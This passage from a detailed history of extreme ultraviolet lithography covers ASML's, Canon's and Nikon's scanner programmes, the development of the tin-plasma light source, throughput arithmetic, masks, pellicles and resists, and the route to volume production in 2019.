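The vacuum made maintenance difficult. After any repair that opened the chamber, pumping the air back out would take about ten hours. ASML's engineers wanted parts that would last ten years, and compared the job to designing equipment for space. They allowed less than 3 nm of carbon to build up on a mirror over its whole life. The American test stand had collected 20 to 30 nm in 20 months.

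EUV masks were hard to protect from dust. A DUV mask has a pellicle, a transparent film that holds dust far enough from the pattern to keep it out of focus. The films engineers had tried for EUV absorbed half the light on each pass, and because light reflects off an EUV mask, it would cross the film twice, leaving only a quarter. ASML preferred to do without a pellicle and cover the mask whenever it was not in use. The masks also still had too many defects, and Tanimoto reported that progress in reducing them had stalled, or even reversed, when suppliers moved from round silicon wafers to standard square masks.

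Resists involved a trade-off between speed and quality. Uzawa, Kubo and Tsuji (2007), in *EUVL Development Status of Canon*, compared four resists against a target of 32 nm lines, 10 millijoules of light per square centimetre and edges no rougher than 1.6 nm. None met all three requirements. The smoothest had a roughness of 2.3 nm but needed 49 millijoules, which would cut the throughput of a scanner limited by its light source to about a fifth of what it would be at 10 millijoules. The fastest needed only 6 millijoules, but its lines were 45 nm wide and their edges rougher than 10 nm.

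VerWey lists much the same problems for the mid-2000s, and adds the lifetime of the light source and the need for optics good enough for the 32 nm node. By then, VerWey writes, the industry could see that EUV would not be ready until the end of the decade, if ever. In 2005 several researchers declared it "headed for failure", and one keynote speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

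This mood lasted for years. IEEE Spectrum reported that the lithography expert Chris Mack had bet his Lotus car that nobody would submit a paper on EUV to the field's main conference in 2011. People were still discussing EUV there that year, but those polled at one session unanimously named it the industry's biggest challenge and the new technology most likely to fail to win adoption, according to ElectroIQ (2011). The sceptics were wrong about the outcome but closer than the toolmakers on the timing, since the first phone with EUV-printed chips was still eight years away.

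### How immersion DUV removed the urgency

Chipmakers could tolerate these delays because DUV kept improving. In 2003, SemiWiki recalls, the industry expected to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm in 2007 and to EUV in 2009. By 2005 both dates had slipped by two years, and immersion then made the 157 nm step unnecessary. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so the light's wavelength shrinks inside it:

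193 nm / 1.44 ≈ 134 nm

The effective wavelength of immersion lithography is shorter than 157 nm, and toolmakers could get it with a laser they already used. Immersion scanners went on the market in 2006.

ASML showed results from both immersion and EUV lithography in February 2006. Photonics Online (2006) reported that its newest immersion scanner, with a numerical aperture of 1.2, had printed dense 42 nm lines and was good enough for volume production at the 45 nm node. The EUV machine, which ASML had not yet shipped, had produced proof-of-concept images of 35 nm lines, 7 nm narrower than the immersion scanner's.

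Immersion lithography seemed to be near its end. By the Rayleigh formula, printing 42 nm lines at an aperture of 1.2 requires a k1 of 0.26, and the physical limit is 0.25. Burn Lin, a pioneer of immersion, wrote in *Sober view on extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2006) that the need for a successor "cannot be more urgent". The paper also set out to list EUV's critical problems.

Multipatterning removed this deadline. The limit on k1 restricts how close lines can be in a single exposure, but a chipmaker can print every second line, etch those, and then print the others in the gaps. Alternatively, it can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two narrower lines in its place. SemiWiki put the practical limit at 80 nm from one line to the next with a single exposure, and about 50 nm with double patterning. The extra steps cost money, and with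 two exposures the second set of lines has to land within a few nanometres of its intended place. But multipatterning worked with machines that chipmakers already owned. They used it to reach the 32 and 22 nm nodes, according to Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014).

EUV now had to compete on cost. Resor (2010) reported that most chipmakers expected EUV to be significantly cheaper than double patterning if a scanner could expose 60 wafers an hour. ASML's research machines exposed only five wafers an hour.

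The delay also made the technical target harder. Canon's Phil Ware noted that the industry's roadmap had postponed the successor to optical lithography by six nodes, from 180 nm in the 1992 edition to 45 nm a decade later. ASML's engineers had expected EUV to start with a k1 near one, which would have made printing easy. At an aperture of 0.25, the k1 for two line widths is:

- 45 nm lines: 45 × 0.25 / 13.5 ≈ 0.83
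- 22 nm lines: 22 × 0.25 / 13.5 ≈ 0.41

Half the margin was gone by the time the machines arrived, so toolmakers needed larger apertures and better mirrors and resists than they had planned for. Any later builder faces the same difficulty if it wants to match the machines its rivals are selling when it finishes, rather than the ones they were selling when it started.

### The machines that the three companies built

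ASML's prototype group was small in 2001 but grew to about 250 people at its peak, including staff at partners such as Zeiss, Philips and the Dutch research institute TNO, according to the Dutch society for precision engineering (DSPE, 2006). In August 2006 ASML announced that it had shipped two machines, one to the research centre IMEC in Belgium and one to the State University of New York at Albany. Both were full-field scanners, which can expose as large an area as a production machine, with a numerical aperture of 0.25 and light sources from Philips Extreme UV. ASML (2006) called them research systems and said that pre-production machines could ship as early as 2009, "depending on customer commitment".

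The two centres used them to learn how to work with EUV. Albany printed the first full-field test chips in 2008, and IMEC had measured dense 28 nm lines by 2009 (Hermans, Baudemprez and colleagues, *Stability and imaging of the ASML EUV alpha demo tool*, 2009).

From 2002 Canon and Nikon worked on EUV partly through the Japanese association EUVA. VerWey lists its other members as the light-source makers Komatsu, Ushio and Gigaphoton, and the chipmakers Fujitsu, NEC, Renesas and Toshiba, which were potential customers for the scanners. NEDO, a government technology agency, paid for some of the work.

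Canon began with a small machine. *Canon's Development Status of EUVL Technologies* (Uzawa, 2006) described a two-mirror system with a numerical aperture of 0.3 and a field of 0.2 by 0.6 mm, about a seven-thousandth the area of a production field. Exposures began in September 2006, and Selete, a Japanese research consortium, later used the machine to print 26 nm lines. The machine was for testing resists, but Canon also used it as practice for building a full scanner. EUVA supplied the light source and developed an ion-beam tool for shaping mirrors, and Canon tested full-size stages in vacuum.

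In October 2007 Canon planned a six-mirror, full-field machine that would expose more than 80 wafers an hour with a 115-watt source. Uzawa and colleagues expected a pre-production version in "2010 at best case", three years after Canon's earlier target date for production.

Nikon got further, with a full-field scanner called EUV1. It shipped one at the end of 2008, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?*. *Nikon EUVL development progress update* (Miura, Murakami and colleagues, 2009) reported 32 nm lines scanned across a whole wafer and 25 nm lines with the stages at rest. *Recent progress in developing an extreme ultraviolet full-field exposure tool at Selete* (2009) also reported 25 nm at rest, but only 45 nm when scanning. The same optics made the static and scanned images, so the stages or their alignment probably caused most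 of the difference.

By early 2011 Intel had finished evaluating EUV1. Nikon reported that the machine had resolved 22 nm lines and performed well throughout the tests. The company also said its mirrors were now good enough for volume production.

| Machine | In use from | Aperture | Field | Finest lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML research machine | 2006 | 0.25 | Full | 28 nm |
| Canon small-field machine | 2006 | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.6 mm | 26 nm |
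| Nikon EUV1 | 2008 | 0.25 | Full | 22 nm |
| ASML NXE:3100 | 2010 | 0.25 | Full | 27 nm (specification) |

Nikon's claim about its mirrors is plausible. Miura and colleagues gave EUV1's total wavefront error as 0.4 nm. Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009), in *EUVL into production*, gave 0.7 nm for the optics of ASML's pre-production machine. With six mirrors in each machine, the formula used for the American test stand gives these average errors per mirror:

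- Nikon: 0.4 / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.08 nm
- ASML: 0.7 / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.14 nm

Given these figures, it is hard to argue that Nikon was far behind, but they do not prove that its mirrors were better, because the companies may have counted fine ripples differently. Canon had more work left, since its small machine had an error of 0.71 nm with only two mirrors, or 0.25 nm per mirror, and its six-mirror machine needed 0.1 nm per mirror to meet its target.

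ASML's pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, was meant to expose 60 wafers an hour. For most customers, ASML replaced the Philips source with a laser-produced plasma source from Cymer, a Californian company. In September 2009 this source reached 70 watts in bursts of 0.4 seconds, but engineers ran it at 50 watts when they held the dose of light steady to within 0.35%, as printing requires. Laser Focus World's *Cymer and ASML ship first EUV source that could extend Moore's law* put the power needed for 60 wafers an hour at 100 watts. The first NXE:3100 produced light at a Samsung research site on Christmas Eve 2010, well before anyone had a source strong enough for a factory.

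### Why Canon and Nikon left

Canon's commitment had been tentative for some time. In October 2006, Uzawa said the company would set the schedule for its full-field machine in mid-2007. A year later, it had postponed that decision to the end of 2007. Canon was still presenting work on the machine in February 2009 (*Development Status of Canon's Full-Field EUV Tool*, 2009), but VerWey writes that by September it had decided to leave.

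Between those dates the market was collapsing. Silicon Semiconductor's *Lithography sales dropped 47%* reported that revenue from lithography machines fell by 25% in 2008 and a further 47% in 2009. That left revenue at about 40% of its 2007 level. The timing suggests that the downturn was the deciding factor in Canon's exit, as its programme had reported no technical failure. A 32% fall in chip sales in 2001 had already strained research budgets.

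ASML went through the same downturns, but it had more profitable products to support it. In 2001 Nikon sold 41.6% of all lithography machines, Canon 34.8% and ASML 22.4%. By 2011 ASML had 57% of unit sales and nearly 82% of revenue. It gained this lead through immersion scanners. Silicon Semiconductor counted 69 immersion scanners sold in 2008, 54 of them by ASML and 15 by Nikon. These machines cost $30 million or more, so ASML's sales were worth at least $1.6 billion and Nikon's about $450 million. Canon sold none, but it led the market for the simplest machines, which cost about $5 million each.

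Canon had earlier lost time on X-ray proximity lithography, and Nikon on electron projection. Around 2003, Nikon shipped a full-field electron-beam machine to Selete while also studying immersion, 157 nm light and EUV, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Japans hyperactive litho firms*. Electron projection never became fast enough to compete, and Nikon gave it up in 2005.

Some of the money was still useful, because all three methods need precise stages that work in a vacuum. Ware wrote that Canon could reuse its work on stages, vacuum locks, temperature control and mirror polishing, among other things. Tanimoto wrote that Nikon could carry over much of its electron-beam work, including stages, control electronics and software. Neither company gained experience with a powerful EUV source from the method it abandoned, and the source was the problem that took longest to solve.

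Exclusion from the American programme is a weaker explanation for Canon and Nikon's withdrawal from EUV than it may seem. MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* mentions the American refusal to license the two companies alongside their withdrawal, but the events were about a decade apart. Before they withdrew, both companies had dealings with the Americans. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon bonds in 2003, partly to secure Nikon's commitment to EUV, and later tested the company's EUV1 scanner. Canon thanked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for its cooperation in 2006. The exclusion probably deprived both companies of some early learning, and it gave ASML a closer relationship with Intel, but it did not stop Nikon from building a full-field scanner.

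Rising costs had a more direct effect. In 2001 EUV's backers expected a machine to cost $15 to $20 million. According to Silicon Semiconductor, the three machines that ASML shipped in 2011 cost an average of $52 million, about three times that estimate. VerWey puts the price in 2010 at $120 million, but Hofman's history, which VerWey cites for this, gives no price. MIT Technology Review reports more than $100 million for the far more productive machines of 2017, so VerWey's figure may belong to a later model.

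Few customers could pay that much, and ASML had orders for only five pre-production machines. At $52 million each, the five would bring in $260 million, less than ASML spent on EUV in an average year. According to MIT Technology Review, ASML spent $6.5 billion on developing EUV over 17 years, or about $380 million a year. So few orders could hardly support three competing programmes, and even ASML asked its largest customers for development money in 2012.

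Nikon scaled back its EUV plans before it left. In mid-2010 it announced a production machine for 2014 or 2015, and in early 2011 it proposed using immersion down to about 20 nm and saving EUV for 16 nm and below. Its development leader, Katsuhiko Murakami, argued that a machine with an aperture of 0.32 to 0.35 would serve only one generation of chips, so EUV needed an aperture above 0.4. The larger aperture would have required harder optics and another long development programme. Nikon stopped EUV development later in 2011, a decision VerWey attributes to escalating costs.

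Murakami's argument proved too pessimistic. ASML put a 0.33 NA machine into production, and it was still the standard model in 2025. But Nikon could not count on this in 2011, and it already had a smaller immersion business to protect.

### Could they have done it?

These exits could mean that even expert lithography companies could not master EUV. The missed dates and EUV1's trouble with scanning at Selete support this reading. Canon never reported a finished full-field machine, and Nikon never showed that it could expose wafers at a production rate, though ASML had not shown this by 2011 either. ASML's advantage at the time was that customers had its pre-production machine and its source supplier was making progress.

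The other explanation, that the companies could have succeeded but had no business case, fits Nikon better. It had built a complete scanner with good optics, and Intel had tested it. Japanese companies were also developing the kind of light source that eventually worked, in which a carbon dioxide laser hits tin. Uzawa and colleagues showed in 2007 that this was one of two candidates left for volume production, and Gigaphoton and Komatsu were working on it. Canon and Nikon's later work also suggests that they left for business reasons. Canon spent a decade on a cheaper way of making advanced chips, and in January 2024 it hoped to start shipping the machines within two years, according to Fortune (2024). Nikon kept developing immersion scanners, and its *Products archive* lists one that exposes 250 wafers an hour.

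The evidence is thinner for Canon, whose mirrors still needed to improve and which had not carried out most of its production plans. For Nikon, the best explanation combines the two readings. Nikon could make a research machine, and probably a pre-production machine, but the remaining work on source power and reliability would take so long and was so uncertain that a company with a fifth of the immersion market could not justify paying for it.

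The reason Nikon failed matters to a state that does not need a profit. If Nikon lacked the ability, money alone would not have saved it, and a newcomer with less experience should expect to take longer than ASML did. If Nikon lacked only a business case, a government could have kept it going through the unprofitable years. ASML took 13 years to get from its first research machines to phones with EUV-printed chips, and at that pace Nikon would have reached the same point in about 2021.

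Such a government would also have to pay for more than the scanner. Tanimoto warned in 2003 that the scanner might be "only half of the problem", because masks, resists and sources required inventions outside a toolmaker's expertise. Chipmakers also have to run unreliable machines in their factories, find the faults and report them to the builder. A commercial toolmaker's customers do this because they expect to save money eventually, but a government would have to order its chipmakers to do it or compensate them for lost production. Japan's government paid for research on sources and mirrors, but this did not create buyers for the finished machines, and Canon and Nikon both left EUV.

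Nikon also had advantages that a new entrant could not buy quickly. It had made leading scanners for decades, sold immersion machines, and could work with Intel and buy parts abroad. A country without these advantages and under export controls would start well behind where Nikon stopped.

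## 2010 to 2019: raising the light source's power and reaching volume production

When Nikon stopped work on EUV in 2011, ASML had good optics and customers with pre-production scanners, but its light source delivered only about 10 watts. Martin van den Brink, ASML's technology chief, admitted that year that the source was "obviously not a great story". The industry had planned to start using EUV around 2010, and Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000 watt EUV source power* names the weak source as by far the main reason for the delay.

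### From xenon to tin

A source makes EUV light by heating a small amount of material into a plasma at several hundred thousand degrees. The American test stand used xenon, a gas that leaves no deposit on mirrors. But xenon emits most strongly near 11 nm, outside the band that the scanner's mirrors reflect. Tin emits most strongly at almost exactly the right wavelength, as Fomenkov showed in *EUV Source for Lithography* (2018). However, tin is a metal and coats everything near it.

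Engineers also had to choose how to heat the material. A discharge source uses a strong electric current, so it needs no giant laser. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) reports that discharge sources looked the most promising in the early 2000s. ASML's research machines of 2006 used them. But the plasma heats and erodes the electrodes right beside it, and this gets worse as the power rises. A laser can heat a target from a distance, which leaves room around the target for a large mirror to gather the light. Cymer, later ASML's source supplier, chose tin and a carbon dioxide laser in 2006. A year later it was promoting a 30-watt source, but the output was unstable.

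The next problem was how to put tin in front of the laser. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes attempts with solid cylinders, thin tapes, sprays and liquid filaments. Each supplied more tin than the laser could turn into light, and the rest flew off as debris. Small droplets wasted much less tin.

### What happens to each droplet

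A droplet generator melts tin and uses gas pressure to push it through a fine nozzle. The jet breaks into about five million tiny drops a second. The nozzle vibrates in a pattern that makes these drops merge, a hundred at a time, into 50,000 larger droplets a second, each 20 to 30 micrometres wide.

Each droplet explodes when the laser hits it, and the blast can deform the next one. The droplets therefore have to be far apart, which means they have to travel fast. At a pressure of about 70 atmospheres they moved at 41 metres a second and were only 0.8 mm apart. The engineers wanted a gap of 1.5 mm:

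50,000 per second × 1.5 mm = 75 metres per second

Droplet speed rises roughly with the square root of pressure, so this increase takes more than three times the pressure. The droplet generators also had to run for weeks without stopping. New materials and better protection of the tin from contamination helped them last longer. *EUV Source for High Volume Manufacturing* (Fomenkov, 2017) reports that by late 2017 a generator ran for 780 hours on average. The best one lasted 2,700 hours.

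**The pre-pulse.** The main laser beam is about 400 micrometres wide where it meets the tin. A droplet 27 micrometres wide would catch less than half a percent of it:

(27 / 400)² ≈ 0.005

So a weaker laser pulse hits the droplet first and spreads it into a thin disc or mist as wide as the beam. Without this step, Cymer's sources turned only about 1% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. The first pre-pulse systems reached 2.5%. The team then found that a low-density cloud worked better than a disc because the laser could heat more of the tin. Conversion rose to 6%. The cloud also threw out slower ions, which did less damage to the collector mirror.

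The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser, then turns the spread-out tin into plasma. In Cymer's first commercial design, the droplet acted as one of the laser's mirrors, so the laser fired automatically whenever a droplet crossed its focus. This timed the pulses precisely without sensors, but stray reflections drained the stored energy too early, and the engineers could not control the shape of the pulse.

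They replaced this design with a small seed laser, which makes a well-shaped pulse, and a chain of amplifiers that strengthen it. Sensors now had to track each droplet so that the pulse would hit it. The new design reached 30 watts of EUV light in the laboratory, and 50 watts with a pre-pulse. Then the lenses that focused the beam began to overheat, and three amplifiers could not supply enough power. Cymer switched to focusing mirrors and added a fourth amplifier.

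**Collecting the light.** The plasma emits light in all directions. The collector, a mirror with a hole in the middle for the laser beam, covers about 40% of those directions and focuses the light on the entrance to the scanner. In 2017 it reflected only 41% of the light that hit it, compared with about 70% for the best flat multilayer mirrors. One reason is that some light strikes its outer parts at such a steep slant that the mirror reflects only one of the light's two polarisations.

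**Keeping tin off the collector.** Hydrogen flows through the vessel at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. It slows the fast tin ions, carries away heat, and cleans the mirror. The plasma splits some hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin:

Sn + 4H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas that pumps can remove. But stannane breaks up when it touches tin-covered surfaces, and puts the tin back. Tin on the vessel's walls can also drip onto the collector, which faces upwards. The engineers used a strong flow of fresh hydrogen to sweep the stannane out before it could break up. They can use only a limited amount of hydrogen, because it also absorbs EUV light, typically up to 20 or 30% of it.

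Early collectors had no protective top layer and lasted an average of 7 billion pulses (Banine, 2013, *EUV lithography*), or 39 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. A protective layer raised the average to 42 billion. By late 2018, collectors lasted about 150 billion pulses, or 35 days of continuous firing, at much higher power.

### Where the extra power came from

The source's output is the product of four factors:

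source power = laser power on the tin × conversion × share reaching the scanner × (1 − reserve)

The reserve is power that the source holds back so that it can correct for weak pulses. Without it, some chips would get too little light. Fomenkov's publications give three of the factors for different years, and the share that reached the scanner follows from the result:

| | 2011 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
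| Laser power on the tin | 8 kW | 12 kW | 21.5 kW |
| Conversion to EUV | 0.8% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Reserve | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Share reaching the scanner (calculated) | 28% | 24% | 22% |
| Source power | 10 W | 50 W | 250 W |

Laser power on the tin rose by a factor of 2.7, while conversion rose by a factor of 7.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how to shape the tin and the pulse, rather than from a bigger laser. This differed from the plan in November 2013, which was to reach 250 watts with a 47-kilowatt laser and a conversion of 3.3%. Banine also presented a computer model in which the highest possible conversion was 5.5%, slightly below what the team later achieved.

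The lasers still had to be far more powerful than the industrial carbon dioxide lasers used to cut steel, which deliver a few kilowatts. Trumpf, a German laser maker, built a 40-kilowatt laser for ASML that is so large it sits one floor below the scanner.

The San Diego team got stuck at about 80 watts and spent about a year going back to basics, according to *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2021). Stray light in the laser was causing the problem. An amplifier transfers its stored energy to any light that passes through, including reflections travelling the wrong way, and beyond a certain strength these reflections make the whole chain unstable. The team solved this with a module that isolates the seed laser from the amplifiers. On the night before Christmas Eve, probably in 2014 or 2015, they switched on a prototype with better isolation and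 measured 160 watts. Soon afterwards it passed 200. They spent the next six months on engineering adjustments to reach the final power level, and this was the most frustrating period of all.

One of the engineers, Alex Schafgans, remembered that earlier, when the source first produced one millijoule of EUV light per pulse, a supervisor pointed out that they needed five. At 50,000 pulses a second, one millijoule per pulse gives 50 watts and five give 250.

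### Promises and results

Cymer and ASML announced targets throughout these years and often missed them:

| Date | Promised | Source power achieved | Throughput | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | 20 W by year end | 10 W at customers | About 6 wafers an hour | No figure |
| Early 2013 | 105 W for production | 40 W | 30 an hour | No figure |
| Late 2013 | 70 wafers an hour in 2014, 125 in 2015 | 50 W | Up to 50 an hour in the factory | No figure |
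| Mid-2014 | 500 wafers a day by year end | Over 40 W at customers | 637 in the best day | No figure |
| 2016 | Productivity for volume production | 125 W at customers, 210 W in the laboratory | 1,500 a day over three days | Regularly above 80% |
| July 2017 | 250 W at customers in early 2018 | 250 W at ASML | 125 an hour at ASML | No figure |
| November 2018 | 88% availability by year end | 250 W at several customers | 140 an hour in an ASML test | 70 to 80% |
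| November 2019 | Nearly 90% availability in 2020 | 250 W at customers | 170 an hour at ASML, new model | Above 85%, source only |

The promise of 20 watts comes from a Cymer talk at the EUVL Symposium (2011), and the production target of 105 watts comes from Silicon Semiconductor. *Cymer pushes high-yielding EUV source to 55W* (2013) reported the 30 wafers an hour. In January 2014 ASML promised 125 wafers an hour for the following year, but it did not reach that speed until July 2017, even in its own factory. The daily totals for 2014 (from ASML's *Update on performance of NXE:3300B EUV system at customer site*) and 2016 (from ASML, 2017) describe the best short runs, and ASML called the 637 wafers "only a single data point".

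Source power also depends heavily on how engineers measure it. In October 2017, Semiconductor Digest's *EUVL Technology Status Update* (2017) gave four figures for much the same technology:

- 375 watts in short bursts in the laboratory
- 250 watts from a source running on its own
- 148 watts from a source connected to a scanner at ASML
- 130 watts at customers

The team held 210 watts for an hour in the laboratory in the winter of 2015–16, but customers did not have that much power until about two years later. Semiconductor Engineering reported in July 2017 that the new scanner, the NXE:3400B, would at first ship with a 140-watt source, although ASML had just reached 250 watts.

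Availability also rose unevenly. It was regularly above 80% for ASML's machines in 2016, but the NXE:3400B was at only 40% in early 2018 and took most of that year to reach 70 to 80%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2016 figure describes good four-week periods and the 2018 figures are worldwide averages. Still, the new model evidently brought new faults, even though ASML had been shipping EUV machines for more than a decade.

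Some remedies were simple in principle. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) reports that the 2019 source had separate modules and extra doors so technicians could replace the collector in under eight hours. Its droplet generator could also be refilled with tin without stopping.

### What 250 watts buys

A scanner's throughput depends on how long it takes to give each wafer enough light:

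time per wafer = dose × exposed area / power at the wafer + handling time

The dose is the light energy that the resist needs per square centimetre. Handling time covers everything else, such as swapping wafers, aligning them and moving from one field to the next. The calculation below uses these values:

- Dose: 20 millijoules per square centimetre, the value in ASML's standard test
- Exposed area: 96 fields of 2.6 by 3.3 cm, or 824 square centimetres, from the same test
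- Share of the source power that reaches the wafer: 0.44% (assumed)
- Handling time: 10.5 seconds (assumed)

The two assumed values are the ones that fit ASML's results of 126 wafers an hour at 207 watts and 140 at 246 watts. They also predict 100 wafers an hour at 148 watts, where ASML measured 104.

Each wafer needs 0.020 × 824 ≈ 16.5 joules of light. For the two sources:

- 10 W: 16.5 J / 0.044 W + 10.5 s ≈ 385 s, or 9 wafers an hour
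- 250 W: 16.5 J / 1.1 W + 10.5 s ≈ 25.5 s, or 141 wafers an hour

With the weak source, a scanner running nonstop would expose about 220 wafers a day. In 2014 chipmakers wanted 500 a day just to qualify a manufacturing process, according to Evertiq. An ASML manager said in TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* that 125 wafers an hour was "the magic number" for cost-efficient volume production.

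The assumed 0.44% is much lower than the 2% that eleven mirrors would pass at their best wavelength. At 0.44%, only about 1 of the 250 watts exposes the wafer, compared with 5 at 2%. Some of the difference probably comes from light at the edges of the wavelength band, which each mirror weakens more, and some from light that misses the field during scanning. Fomenkov and colleagues' own planning figures imply an even lower share, 0.28%.

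The formula also shows why more power eventually brings less benefit. Raising power 25-fold, from 10 to 250 watts, multiplies throughput by only 15. Doubling power to 500 watts would raise throughput only from 141 to 200 wafers an hour, because handling would then take longer than exposure. ASML reached 170 an hour in 2019 partly by handling wafers faster and improving the optics.

Actual production was much slower than the test. In 2018 one customer averaged over 1,000 wafers a day for six weeks, less than a third of what 140 an hour would give around the clock. Downtime explains part of the gap. Production resists also often need a higher dose, and a factory does not always have a wafer ready for the machine.

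### Money from customers and the purchase of Cymer

By 2012, ASML was short of cash while chipmakers were evaluating its first EUV machines, VerWey writes. The company asked its three most important customers to invest. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each, in return for shares and faster development.

Much less than $6 billion seems to have gone into research. ASML (2018) recorded income of €94 million from the programme in 2016 and €96 million in 2017, and expected to spend about €350 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2018. At that rate, the customers' contributions covered less than a tenth of its research costs. Most of their money probably paid for the shares.

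The investment may have mattered more as a commitment. Three chipmakers now owned part of the company whose unreliable machines they were testing, which gave them an extra reason to continue. The investment also gave suppliers a reason to expect buyers. Nikon and Canon had no comparable backing when they gave up on EUV.

ASML also decided to take control of the light source by buying Cymer. It offered $2.5 billion in late 2012 and completed the purchase on 30 May 2013. Intel had earlier put $20 million into Cymer to keep it going. ASML said in its report for 2013 that the main purpose of both the customer investment and the takeover was to speed up the next generation of lithography.

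It is hard to tell how much the takeover helped. Cymer had already raised its light source's power from 10 watts in 2011 to 40 in early 2013, and had tested the pre-pulse that made later progress possible. The remaining work involved fitting the source and scanner together and keeping them running at customers' plants, which is easier for one company than for two. But ASML worked almost as closely with suppliers it did not own. Peter Leibinger of Trumpf described the partnership with ASML and Zeiss as a "virtually merged company", in which the firms opened their books to one another and exchanged staff. In 2016 ASML bought 24.9% of Zeiss's chip-optics business for about €1 billion and promised it €220 million for research on the next generation of mirrors.

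### Masks, pellicles and resists

A stronger source was of little use without a clean mask. The scanner copies the mask's pattern onto every field, so a single particle in the wrong place can spoil the same chip in each of about a hundred fields on every wafer until somebody notices. Flaws buried in the mask's multilayer can do the same. Makers of blank masks had to produce them with fewer flaws, and chipmakers can sometimes shift the pattern so that its absorber covers a remaining flaw.

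One of ASML's two approaches to particles was to keep them off the mask with cleaner parts, a curtain of hydrogen and better control of static electricity. By 2018 the best results were about one new particle for every 10,000 wafers, close to the target for volume production, but the machines did not yet achieve this consistently.

The alternative was a pellicle, a protective film that ASML's engineers had hoped in 2003 to do without. ASML had a suitable material by early 2014 and showed a full-size film without defects in 2017. By late that year, it had confirmed that the film could withstand source power only up to 140 watts, so a more powerful source could overheat it.

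By 2018 the film let 83% of the light through on each of its two passes:

0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69

Almost a third of the light was therefore lost. ASML measured 116 wafers an hour with a pellicle, against 140 without one. In 2019 its pellicle films survived 10,000 wafers at 250 watts with almost no change, but the next version, which would let 88% of the light through, was not due until mid-2020. Volume production began before the pellicle was fully ready, and chipmakers could either use one and accept a slower scanner or go without and risk dirt on the mask.

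Resists improved too, but there was no sudden breakthrough. Fomenkov's 2019 talk included measurements by the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, of the best resists for 16 nm lines. The researchers combined resolution, edge roughness and dose in one number, for which lower is better:

Z = (line width)³ × (edge roughness)² × dose

Z shows whether a resist has improved overall or has only improved in one of the three while getting worse in another. Between 2013 and 2019, Z fell from 4.0 to 1.9 (in units of 10⁻⁸ mJ·nm³). Roughness fell from 4.4 to 3.5 nm, and the dose fell from 50 to 37 millijoules per square centimetre. Some resists from the years in between needed only 21 to 23 millijoules per square centimetre, but their edges were rougher, at 5.3 to 5.5 nm.

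The dose needed for smooth lines was therefore still nearly twice the 20 millijoules used in ASML's test. With the values used above, a 250-watt scanner at a dose of 37 millijoules would expose about 94 wafers an hour instead of 141, so a chipmaker who wanted smooth lines could not get the advertised throughput.

### The "production" machine of 2013 and the start of production

ASML shipped the first NXE:3300B, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, in 2013. VerWey calls it ASML's first EUV production system. Its optics were good enough for production, since it had printed 13 nm lines in a single exposure by November of that year. But its source produced about 50 watts at best, and customers used the machine to develop their processes, so under the six milestones it was still a pre-production machine.

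Chipmakers had to postpone EUV repeatedly. Hans Meiling, an ASML vice president, recalled in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* that "every year it was always one more year". The industry had expected EUV first at the 45 nm node, then at 28 nm, and then at 16 or 14 nm. In 2014 several customers were preparing it for 10 nm. It entered logic production at about the 7 nm node, six years after the first machine intended for production shipped.

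Customers got a great deal of practice in those years, exposing about 46,000 wafers on the first pre-production model by mid-2013 and 4.5 million on later models by mid-2019, more than half of those since January 2018. Samsung and TSMC began shipping chips made with EUV in 2019. In ASML's annual report, ASML (2019), chief executive Peter Wennink named 2019 as the year when EUV "really broke through".

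Shipments followed the same slow start and late rise:

| Year | EUV scanners shipped |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 |
| 2014 | 4 or 5 |
| 2015 | 2 |
| 2016 | 3 or 4 |
| 2017 | 10 |
| 2018 | 18 |
| 2019 | 26 |

The figures for 2013 to 2017 come from ASML's announcements and a chart in Fomenkov's 2018 talk, which differ by one machine in 2014 and 2016. ASML had hoped to ship up to 11 machines in 2013, so even that year was a disappointment. Chipmakers received about two-thirds of the machines in the table during 2018 and 2019, after the light source had reached 250 watts.

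By then the difficulty was building enough scanners. AnandTech's *ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* reports that ASML had aimed for 20 in 2018 and 30 in 2019, and missed both targets because demand exceeded what it and its suppliers could make. Trumpf took ten weeks to assemble each laser, and had built a new factory with ten production bays to make up to 50 a year.

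## Where the years went

Samsung and TSMC began selling chips made with EUV in 2019. The technology took nine to 33 years to get that far, depending on where the count starts.

| Start | What happened | Years to 2019 | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Kinoshita presented the first images | 33 | The whole path from principle to product, including years when few people worked on it |
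| 1997 | EUV LLC hired the American laboratories, and ASML started its own programme | 22 | An organised effort that began with useful mirror coatings but no scanner |
| 2001 | The laboratories finished their test stand, and ASML set up a prototype group | 18 | A toolmaker's work after others had shown that a complete scanner could print |
| 2006 | ASML shipped two research machines | 13 | The step from a research machine to production |
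| 2010 | ASML shipped its first pre-production machine | 9 | The work of making a scanner productive once its optics were good |

The intervals overlap, so people who quote 33 years and people who quote nine may agree on every date. The longest count is the least useful for estimating how fast a large effort could go, because Kinoshita worked with about five colleagues and the American groups spent years looking for money. ASML writes that EUV took more than two decades to develop, which matches the count from 1997. The count from 2010 applies only to a builder who already has the optics, the stages and people who know how to assemble them.

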